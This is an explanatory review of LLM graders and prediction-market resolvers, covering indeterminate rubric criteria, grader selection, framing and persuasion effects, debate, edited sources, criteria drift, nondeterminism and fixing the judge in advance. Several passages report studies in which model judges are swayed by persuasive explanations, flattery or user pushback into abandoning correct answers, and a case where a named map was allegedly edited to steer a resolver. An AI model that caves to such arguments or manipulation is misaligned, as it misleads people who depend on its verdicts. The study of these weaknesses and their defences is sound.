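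Forcing physicians to choose between "met" and "not met" can lead researchers to select the wrong grader. For example, of 100 answers to the parent's question, 40 might clearly advise seeing a doctor, 40 might clearly not, and 20 might use wording like "it might be worth ringing", for which both verdicts are defensible. The physicians mark those 20 "not met". Grader A makes ten mistakes on the clear answers but also marks the borderline ones "not met", so it agrees with the physicians on 90 answers. Grader B makes no mistakes on the clear answers but marks the borderline ones "met", so it agrees with them on only 80.

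| | Correct on the 80 clear answers | Verdict on the 20 borderline answers | Agreement with the physicians' forced choices | Defensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 70 | Not met | 90% | 90% |
| Grader B | 80 | Met | 80% | 100% |

Researchers who looked only at agreement would choose A, which misread ten answers, over B, which misread none. They would see the problem if they let the physicians mark every verdict they considered reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these verdicts a response set. The physicians would then mark both verdicts for the 20 borderline answers, and only A's ten mistakes would count against either grader.

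Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment toxic, with nine commercial models as graders. They asked the models for both a single label and a response set, and the models handled borderline items very differently. When a model had labelled a summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across the models. Selecting a grader by its agreement with forced choices led to results up to 31% worse than selecting it with response sets.

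On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. The error in GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate was 28 percentage points larger.

The datasets in this experiment contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated what people's response sets might have been under a range of assumptions. The results therefore show that forced choices can mislead researchers badly, but not how often they do in practice. The models tested are also old. The remedy requires fairly little extra data, however, because in the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items worked nearly as well as having them for every item.

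The medical studies may show signs of the same problem. Qwen3.8-27B matched or beat much larger models in Hisada and colleagues' test, and it did better with its reasoning turned off. In ClinConsensus, even the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.777, above GPT-5.1's 0.759. The smaller models are unlikely to have understood the answers better. They may have shared more of the physicians' habits on borderline criteria, in which case the usual way of choosing a grader partly rewards shared habits rather than better understanding.

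### Error and indeterminacy need different remedies

A grader makes an error when it gives the wrong verdict on a criterion that has a right one. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* (Ahmed, Sahai and Leong) measured such errors by having 14 models judge whether feedback on 366 faulty Python programs correctly described the programs' faults. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback in a set were correct, a grader with those rates would be right about 89% of the time while missing three-quarters of the incorrect feedback.

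This calls for a better grader, perhaps a stronger model or one that can run the program instead of only reading it. Asking the same grader again exposes only random errors, as it does with resolvers. When Hisada and colleagues' main grader judged the same answers twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

A better grader cannot remove indeterminacy, because no verdict is there to be found. Suppose ten physicians judge the debatable fever criterion, six say "met" and four say "not met", and all of them stand by their verdicts after reading each other's reasons. An honest score for the answer is an average of the two possible scores, published along with the range from 0.30 to 0.75:

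0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.57

The rubric's author can also rewrite the criterion. If it said "tells the parent to contact a doctor, however tentatively", the answer would meet it and the physicians would have little to disagree about. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of fix wherever possible, including a clearly defined "maybe" option. Rewriting makes sense when the wording was vague by accident. But if physicians disagree about whether three days is the right threshold, a more precise criterion only hides the disagreement, and a distribution of verdicts is more informative.

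Researchers can find out whether a disagreement comes from a grader's error or an indeterminate criterion by showing the graders each other's reasons. A physician who says "I missed that sentence" made an error, but if two physicians have read the same sentence and still disagree, the criterion is probably indeterminate. Hisada and colleagues' final review turned every disagreement into a single verdict, which is convenient for scoring but doesn't show which disagreements came from errors.

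GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the ClinConsensus criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An average answer would satisfy about 11 of its 30 criteria according to GPT-5.1 and 15 or 16 according to the physicians. GPT-5.1 might be overlooking things in the answers, or it might be applying a stricter but reasonable standard, and agreement figures alone can't show which. The difference matters a lot for judging whether a model meets a fixed standard, but less for ranking models, since GPT-5.1 and the trained Qwen judge had four of the same models in their top five.

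### How grading differs from resolving

Differences in interpretation probably explain a larger share of disagreements in grading than in resolving, because a grader usually has the whole answer in front of it. By contrast, when DeepSeek disagreed with the official outcome of a disputed market, it could have failed to find a page that the human resolvers had seen.

The distinction weakens when the output is very long. A PaperBench submission is often too long for the judge model to read at once, so the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It can mark a requirement as unmet because the code that satisfies it is in the eleventh file. Bosse and colleagues' agents made the same mistake on the OFAC sanctions question, where they found nothing and concluded that nothing had happened.

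Evaluations can use a split verdict more easily than most markets can. A score of 0.57 can be averaged as easily as 0.75, whereas a market usually has to pay one side, with exceptions such as UMA's "50-50" and Manifold's percentages. But graders usually cannot annul a criterion. HealthBench's grader must return "met" or "not met" even if the criterion contradicts another in the same rubric. Researchers can remove a faulty criterion from the total afterwards, but this changes what the score measures. Without the disputed first criterion, the fever answer would get 6 of 11 points, or 0.55, and the rubric would no longer check whether the parent knew when to see a doctor.

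## How persuasive framing moves a verdict

The way someone presents a case can also change the verdict, even when the facts and criteria stay the same. Suppose a resolver is deciding whether the Port Ellery tram opened in time. The person running the resolver could ask "Did the line miss its deadline?" instead of "Did the line open by June 30?" A trader who bet on NO could send it a polished argument that the June 24 service was only another preview. Or its search could return ten articles about delays and none about the opening. Wording, argument and slanted sources call for different defences, and argument can also make a verdict more accurate.

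### The wording of the question

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model then judged which way the evidence pointed according to each answer. The answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. But two answers to the same positive question agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the inconsistency was random and the framing added about four percentage points. The effect of the framing itself may be slightly smaller, because any rewording can change a model's answer.

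The effect appeared in all eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was 7.7 points in four-turn conversations where the user kept leaning the same way, compared with 3.0 points for single questions.

Naming a particular answer can have a much larger effect. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, finance and medicine, such as which area of law a dispute falls under. Specialists decided the right answers. The models got 55–62% right when the question listed the options neutrally, 70–90% when it favoured the correct option, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Forecasting questions nearly always name one outcome, so a resolver could have the same weakness. However, the largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and all of them had to answer without reasoning first.

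Models that reason before answering may be much less sensitive to framing. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested a classic effect in which people choose differently when told that a programme will save 200 of 600 people than when told that 400 will die. Six models that answered without reasoning chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses. The paper also cites a 2026 test of 20 models by Ge and others, in which conversational models were sensitive to this wording and reasoning models were not. These choices have no correct answer, so the tests measure a shift in preference, and a resolver's verdicts might move less.

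The same scenarios produced a 19-point difference among 198 students, counting only decisions made after reading little or no extra information. The students always saw the gains before the losses, and on different topics, so the comparison is rough. Still, these older models look at least as susceptible as people.

### Arguments from someone with a stake

An interested party can sway a judge without clever rhetoric. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

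| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as arguments built from 41 persuasion techniques. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Explanations had this effect only when they fit the question. Generic filler made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much less willing.

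Overall accuracy hides most of this. It fell by less than two points, because judges who accepted more wrong answers also accepted more right ones. With other mixes of answers, the same rejection rates would give quite different results:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy with no explanation | Accuracy with a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 70% |
| 70% | 53% | 47% |

An evaluation in which most answers are right could therefore show a judge improving while it misses more errors.

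Newer models were less affected on average, but the effect varied between them. GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 27.1% of those that came with a plain one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included, though Luna rejected fewer on a second set of images. Each model judged only 96 wrong answers in the main test, so small differences in one model's figures could be due to chance. These models may also find it harder to check a claim against a picture than against a web page.

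In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive appeals to faulty maths solutions and had 14 models score the solutions from 0 to 5. The appeals, such as flattery, pity or a claim that an expert approves, contained no evidence about the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose by at most 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable to persuasion, but their results for GPT-4o are less alarming. It gave lower scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and maths benchmark, and claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. The paper's average increases also count only the cases where a score went up. Plausible explanations seem to be a bigger risk than flattery, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

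A model's verdict can also depend on how an argument is presented. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's full reasoning. The model either received that reasoning as a user's reply to its answer or compared both answers side by side as a judge. Of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini switched answers more often in conversation. GPT-4.1, for example, switched 36.2% of the time in conversation and 26.5% side by side.

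On average, models abandoned a correct answer 45% of the time in conversation and 31% of the time when the answers were presented side by side. When a user asserted the other answer without giving reasons, models abandoned 76% of their correct answers. A platform would recreate the riskier conversational setup if it let a losing trader reply to the resolver in the conversation where it gave its verdict.

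People may resist a single advocate better than models do, but the evidence is limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two claims about a little-known technology, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one. People's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as judge fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. But the people were close to guessing at the start, so they had much less accuracy to lose.

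### When argument makes a verdict better

An advocate can also point out evidence the judge has missed. If the Port Ellery resolver's search misses the authority's notice, a trader who bet on YES has a strong incentive to supply it.

The best-known early result on how persuasion affects verdicts comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). In this kind of debate, as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes it, two models read a text and argue for opposing answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the debate. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. A likely reason is that the text contains better quotations for the side with the true answer.

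The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

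Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, largely because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models met neither condition. When the judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic present, it did so only 16–31% of the time and otherwise tended to summarise what the two sides had said. The explanation fits all five pairings, but five are too few to establish a rule. Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals.

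Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in debates where neither side had hidden information. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for people and from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by about six points, though this could have been chance.

The paper's title contrasts people who correct themselves with models that do not, but the people had more to correct because about half of them, by design, started with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they were far less accurate than GPT-5.2 had been before it. When the researchers instructed models to start from a similar mix of true and false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points and GPT-4o seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing.

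Debate should help most when one party has a fact that the search missed and the resolver can verify it. Bosse and colleagues' agents could not query the database of OFAC sanctions, for instance, but a trader could have sent them the relevant entries. Debate should help much less with the question of whether Zelensky wore a suit, where nobody was missing a fact and the resolver could side with the better-written argument without reaching a more accurate verdict.

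### A sound verdict from an altered map

Even if no argument sways a resolver, it can reach the wrong verdict because someone has changed its source. a16z crypto describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine whose rules named a particular online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to influence the outcome, though the article does not identify the person or prove the motive.

The resolver reads the rules, opens the named map, checks which side it shows in control, and gives the matching verdict. If the map is wrong, the verdict is wrong even though the resolver followed each step correctly. A more capable model would probably follow the same steps more reliably. An instruction to read the criteria literally makes the problem worse, since it requires the resolver to trust the map even if every news report contradicts it.

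Checking where the data came from would not help either, because the edited map was on the website that the rules named. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can guarantee that data came from a particular website, but not that the data are correct.

A resolver could look for signs of tampering, such as a change just before the deadline that no other source reports or that disappears the next day. It would need archived copies of the map to detect such changes. The rules would also have to specify how to handle a suspicious edit, because a resolver without permission to depart from the map can only flag it.

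Accurate sources can also mislead if they leave out relevant information. Chandramouli and Gernand let their models read a few cards of extra detail before choosing, and most of the cards described drawbacks of the risky option. When the text described losses, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 38% of the time with no cards and 89% after reading two. Some of the increase may come from a change in the prompt's format, and some from the models relying less on the wording. But a resolver faces a similar imbalance when its search returns mostly one side's articles.

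Cai and colleagues found a similar effect when they drew a red box around the object that a proposed answer named. The box was accurate but gave no evidence about whether the answer was right. Even so, judges who had already seen a plain explanation rejected 50.3% of wrong answers with the box, compared with 57.5% without it.

Traders who can submit evidence themselves have a reason to select it in this way. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that is resolved using traders' submissions, with payoffs designed to make submitting all their evidence nearly optimal for each trader. This is a mathematical result, and real traders may not behave as the model assumes.

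### What protects a verdict

The simplest defence against a misleading argument is to hide it from the judge. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, judges who saw no explanation rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than judges who saw a plain one. They also rejected right answers about 11 points more often, so hiding the explanations mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections. Hiding them would make sense where accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

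Hiding everything the parties submit would also throw away useful evidence, so a platform could instead pass on their links and remove the prose around them. The resolver would then see the authority's notice without the trader's account of what it means. The parties could still choose which links to send, so the resolver would also need to run its own search.

The model can also work out its own answer before it reads anyone's argument. Cai and colleagues tried this with ten judges facing persuasive explanations, and it raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with explanations alone. An instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. The effect of that instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of one point for another, so anyone using it would have to test it on their own resolver.

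Telling a model to ignore persuasion is less promising. When Hwang and colleagues tested this on one older model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the instruction weakened some appeals but not others. Asking the model to explain its grade step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language carried over into the explanation.

There is better evidence for showing the model both sides, but the measured gain is small. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models were right about half the time before they saw the other answer. The average switching rates imply that they ended up right about 61% of the time after a rebuttal in conversation and 62% after a side-by-side comparison. In the comparison, models kept many more of their correct answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. The challenger was always right when the model was wrong, so switching answers looked safer than it would be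 with a trader who argues for the same side whether or not it is correct.

Rhetoric can also sway side-by-side judging if only one side uses it. When Hwang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 14B compare pairs of maths solutions, one set won 36% of the comparisons. Adding a persuasive appeal to that set alone raised its share to as much as 42%. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one independent critic, free to agree or disagree, may be more useful than a second advocate. When several models argue with each other, they can also persuade one another to abandon correct verdicts.

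Neutral restatement changes the wording of the question. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a test by Zhang and others in which switching between gain and loss wording for the same probability changed seven models' advice in about a third of cases. Converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the effect. For the Port Ellery question, someone could ask the resolver for the date the first fare-paying passenger travelled, and ordinary software could compare that date with June 30. The resolver would then have no proposed outcome to agree with. This works less well when the dispute is about the meaning of a word such as "suit".

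None of these measures would have exposed the edited map. a16z crypto recommends using diverse, redundant sources, which is reasonable advice but comes without a test. The benefit depends on whether the sources are really independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 5% chance of being wrong and the resolver follows the majority. If their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong about 0.7% of the time:

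3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

If the other two sources copy the first, the chance of a wrong verdict is still 5%. A resolver that finds the same map on three news sites should therefore check whether each site did its own reporting before counting them as three sources.

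## Criteria that change between asking and judging

A resolver can use accurate sources and ignore rhetoric but still apply a different standard from the one the forecasters had in mind. This criteria drift can happen because people revise their standards once they see real cases, or because platforms add to a question's rules after forecasts are in. The model that applies the rules can also give different answers if its provider replaces it, if someone edits its prompt, or even if the same model is run again with the same prompt.

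### People revise their standards as they grade

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of people building automatic graders. The study's tool, EvalGen, uses a language model to suggest criteria and write several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for a grader model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

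Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each spent up to 40 minutes with the tool. By default, they graded GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, but they could choose a different task. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were as they graded. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria.

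Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

Participants also sometimes shared a criterion without noticing that they interpreted it differently. All of them wanted no entities with hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, which matched only what the second participant meant. The first participant worked out the stricter reading only after grading several outputs.

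The study had nine participants, one main task and sessions of less than an hour, so it can't show how common or how large criteria drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting to what the model produced and a different model would produce something else. They compare this to how teachers often update a marking scheme as common errors appear.

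This kind of drift can improve a standard or weaken it. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have loosened it to match what GPT-3.5 Turbo could do. If they then used the looser rule to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with a better model, they would miss part of the better model's advantage.

### Fixed and evolving rubrics

Later work gives some support to keeping a rubric fixed. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model turns an exam into a rubric once and other models grade with it. With the rubric, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without it, scores rose and the judges' scores differed more. But nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer, so the result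 may not carry over to criteria such as "clearly advises seeing a doctor", which have no official answer to copy.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) supports letting criteria evolve. It writes new criteria for each pair of answers after identifying how the two differ, which worked substantially better than writing them from the question alone. This is consistent with Shankar's study, whose participants struggled to list what mattered before seeing any outputs. However, because the criteria change with each pair, the method can pick the better of two answers but can't show whether this year's model meets a standard that last year's failed.

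Revising a rubric can also make it clearer without bringing it closer to what people want. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarifies rubrics without using human grades. The model judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Graders would likewise agree almost perfectly on a fever criterion that required the word "doctor", even though nobody wanted that standard.

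Revising a criterion also may not change how the grader behaves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA models, and had another small model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Still, so many unchanged verdicts suggest that the judge was often responding to something other than the criterion. Anyone who revises a rubric should probably pick a few verdicts that ought to change and check that they do.

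### Clarifications after forecasts are in

On a forecasting platform, changing a question's criteria affects people who have already made forecasts. By February 2025, Manifold had an AI tool that read a question creator's comments and added some of them to the description as dated updates, labelled as AI summaries. One user created a market about the tool, *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*. The tool added two updates to it. One limited the count to comments made before the market closed, a restriction that was not in the original description. The creator later resolved the market to 50%.

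The tool addresses the problem that traders can easily miss a ruling in a long comment thread. In a discussion of AI-written descriptions, one Manifold user complained that creators' "corrections" in the comments could change a question's probability dramatically. But the tool also lets a model decide which remarks become part of the criteria. If the model includes a casual remark, a resolver may later treat it as a rule.

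Polymarket makes such changes itself, in notes headed "Additional context". According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, these notes are for rare, unforeseen circumstances and cannot change a question's fundamental intent, and UMA's voters should consider them. Kalshi also posts clarifications when traders are confused, though according to its *Additional Details* it has no obligation to.

It can be hard to tell whether a clarification explains a question or changes it. Polymarket Guide's *Types* describes a market on whether the United States and China would reach a trade deal before June. A deal seemed unlikely until Polymarket clarified that reciprocal tariff cuts would count as one. Polymarket Guide's *Effects* describes a market on whether President Trump would talk to Brazil's President Lula in October. The price of YES fell from 93 cents to 54 when Polymarket clarified that talks before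 the market's creation did not count.

Polymarket clears all open orders just before it posts a clarification, so nobody buys at an outdated price by accident. This does not protect traders who had already bought YES at 93 cents. Traders can also profit by stirring up concern about a possible clarification and buying from those who sell in alarm.

The timing was worse in the Strategy market. The company sold bitcoin before the deadline of May 31, 2026, but disclosed the sale on June 1, as The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports. Under the rules, the market depended on whether the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline, and the main sources were information from the company and blockchain data. The market was still open when the company disclosed the sale, and the price of YES rose to 81 cents, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket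 Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Polymarket then added a note: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

Here, Polymarket stated its requirement for timely confirmation only after everyone could see which side it would favour. Such a requirement is reasonable, and many questions have one, but traders could not have inferred this one from past practice. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* records a dispute in which Polymarket said, one hour before voting began, that it would allow information published after the deadline.

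The standard can also shift when nobody edits the rules. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* compares two 2025 markets, one on the winner of a motor race in Detroit and one on New York's Democratic mayoral primary. Both sets of rules allowed resolution by a consensus of credible reporting. UMA's voters rejected that consensus for the race and insisted on official confirmation, but the primary resolved on news reports without a dispute. Human resolvers therefore don't provide a fixed standard for measuring how models drift.

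### The same judge, a different verdict

A model judge's verdict can change even when no one intends it to. Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Models can be just as unstable when they resolve forecasting questions, as GPT-4o was on Polymarket's disputed markets.

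Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts more consistent, but some models still vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts flipped between repeated trials. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0, while for GPT-4.1-mini it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini still flipped half the time.

The likely cause is in the hardware. A graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once and may combine their results in a different order each time. Because it rounds as it goes, changing the order can change the total very slightly. This usually has no effect, but when two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning builds on that word.

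This problem is worst in close cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature 0 without changing the model or prompt. Verdicts on individual items varied 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku and 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 40% of the time on close calls. A resolver could therefore look almost perfectly stable when judging football scores but give nearly random verdicts on whether an outfit is a suit.

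Replacing the judge changed the results more than rerunning it did. The researchers could predict the order of the models in 15 comparisons. Twelve came out as expected in every run of the main judge, but only eight did with all four judges. When a provider upgrades its model, it effectively replaces the judge, and the new one may be worse at parts of the job, as Claude Opus 4.8 was on FutureSearch's web research test.

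In December 2025, Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, proposed measuring this variation. *Opinion Fuzzing* suggests putting a question to several models in four to twenty different wordings, perhaps asking each model to answer as a sceptic or a domain expert, and then looking at the distribution of answers. If every model answers YES except when the question includes the word "achievable", that word is probably affecting their answers. An even split under every wording probably means that the rules leave the case open.

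At the prices of the time, 400 calls of about 500 words each would cost $1.33 with GPT-5 and $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5. A resolver that reads ten web pages per run would cost much more. Gooen warns that models share training data and may make the same mistakes, so they can agree closely on a wrong answer. The personas are the least tested part, and he would want evidence that they resemble real experts before relying on them.

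### Hall's case for fixing the judge in advance

In his January 2026 article for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall proposes a way to keep the resolution criteria from changing once trading begins. A market's creator would specify the criteria, the exact version of the model that will judge them, the prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult. A blockchain would store these choices so that nobody could alter them later. Traders could inspect them and stay out of the market if they disliked them. When the question came due, the chosen model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

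Hall points out that a committee or a group of token holders chooses how to read the rules after its members know who will gain from each reading, and they may be among those who gain. Hall notes that traditional finance has the same problem. When a company may have defaulted on its debt, committees of major market participants vote on whether certain insurance-like contracts should pay out, and critics have accused them of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistency. A model chosen in advance has no position in the market, and nobody can instruct it halfway through. Traders can allow for its known tendencies, so Hall's argument requires the model to be predictable but not more accurate than people.

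The proposal would have prevented Polymarket's June 1 note in the Strategy market. The model might still have resolved the market NO, but under rules that everyone could read before betting.

Hall works with the research lab of a16z, which invests in blockchain companies, and he advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. This professional interest is a reason to look for objections he may have left out, though he concedes that models misread articles, that opponents could plant stories in the named sources, and that people would still have to decide what to do about obviously wrong answers.

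### What fixing the judge leaves open

The most practical problem is that the model may no longer be available when the question comes due. Most leading models run on their providers' computers, and providers retire old versions. A blockchain can record a model's name and version, but it can't force a company to keep offering the model. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy, though the best of them are usually somewhat weaker than the leading models that providers host.

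Even a preserved model becomes outdated. A market that had committed to the early prototype of UMA's resolver bot would have had to keep using it a year later, when a much better version was available. Committing to one model in advance therefore has little downside for a question that resolves next month, but possibly a large one for a question that resolves in three years.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a fixed model and prompt can still produce different answers. A trader who lost money could rerun the judge, get the opposite verdict, and have as good a claim to the correct result as the platform. Bankless points to a system from EigenAI that requires identical graphics processors and uses custom software to perform calculations in a fixed order. EigenAI claims that its outputs matched exactly across 10,000 test runs, with little loss of speed.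 If someone challenges a result, independent verifiers rerun the model, and the operator loses its deposit if they get a different result.

If this vendor's claim is right, traders could check that the operator ran the program it had promised. They would still need a saved copy of every page the model read, since a later search might return different ones. Exact reproduction also doesn't make a verdict predictable. Suppose a model answers YES to 11 of 20 reasonable wordings of the suit question and NO to the rest. Reproducible software will give the same answer to the chosen wording every time, but traders who can't see the final evidence in advance may not know which answer that will be. With Gooen's method, they would see that the case is close. A platform could combine the two ideas by fixing all 20 wordings, and a rule for turning the answers into a verdict, when the market opens.

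Even if a question names its sources, their contents can change before it is judged. Official earthquake magnitudes, for example, often change within hours of the first report, so the same model with the same prompt could find a qualifying earthquake at noon and none in the evening. A source can also fail. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes an April 2026 market on the temperature in Paris that depended on a single airport sensor. The sensor contradicted every other weather source in the city, one trader won over $21,000, and the authorities began investigating whether someone had tampered with it.

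Finally, a fixed judge repeats its mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models grading essays were highly consistent, but that each erred in its own direction. A human committee can learn from a bad ruling before the next market, but if a hundred markets commit to the same model, they will all contain the same error. Traders who spot the error can profit from it, and their trades may move prices toward the ruling they expect from the model and away from the probability of the event itself.

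Gensyn, a company developing its own AI resolver, accepts that models' errors are often concentrated and learnable. It would commit to the model's weights and prompt before the market opens, as Hall suggests, but let token holders overturn a verdict by a large majority. In Gensyn's mathematical analysis, the best threshold is one minus the model's error rate, so if the model is wrong 5% of the time, overturning a verdict should take 95% of the vote.

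That would make it very hard for a large token holder to overturn a correct verdict. But when the model is wrong, anyone with just over 5% of the votes can block the correction, and UMA's votes are so concentrated that a single large holder could do this alone. The analysis also assumes that the error rate is known and that each question has a true answer. Gensyn recommends handling ambiguity by writing more precise questions, but doesn't say what the right answer would be for a question like the one about Zelensky's suit.

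### When a change is worth making

A question can be so badly worded that enforcing it as written helps nobody. Suppose the Port Ellery transport authority announces in May that the tram will start regular service on June 24, with free rides for everyone for the first month. Nobody will pay the ordinary fare by June 30, so the question should resolve NO even though the city will have a working tram line. The analyst wanted to know whether people could use the line, so she is tempted to clarify that regular free service counts.

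Ana gave 80% because construction was going well. Ben also expected the line to be finished, but gave 30% because he had read a budget paper proposing the free month. Their Brier scores depend on whether the analyst makes the change:

| | As written (NO) | As clarified (YES) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ben, 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The clarified question is better, but Ben did not answer it. Scoring him on it would penalize him for reading the original more carefully than its author did. The analyst can avoid this by resolving the first question as written and opening a second one with the better wording. If the original wording doesn't support a fair result, she can annul the original question. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user gives the same advice for cases where the creator changed the criteria after people had bet and any resolution would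 be unfair to some of them.

Revising criteria is easier in evaluations than in forecasting because existing answers can be regraded. If a grader changes a criterion after 60 answers, it can regrade all 60 under the new one. A forecaster can't return to the original forecast date and answer the revised question without knowing what has happened since. A change that is good practice in grading can therefore be unfair in forecasting, even if it improves the criteria equally.

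Question writers could get some of the benefit of seeing cases by inventing them before anyone forecasts. One of Shankar's participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Whoever wrote the Strategy question could have written 20 possible outcomes, including a sale on May 31 that the company disclosed on June 1, and run the chosen judge on each. If any verdict was surprising, the writer could have revised the rules before anyone bet money, then published the final verdicts to show traders how the judge interprets the question. Some events would still not match any of the 20 cases, but late disclosure is easy to foresee.

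## Several models voting, debating and passing cases to people

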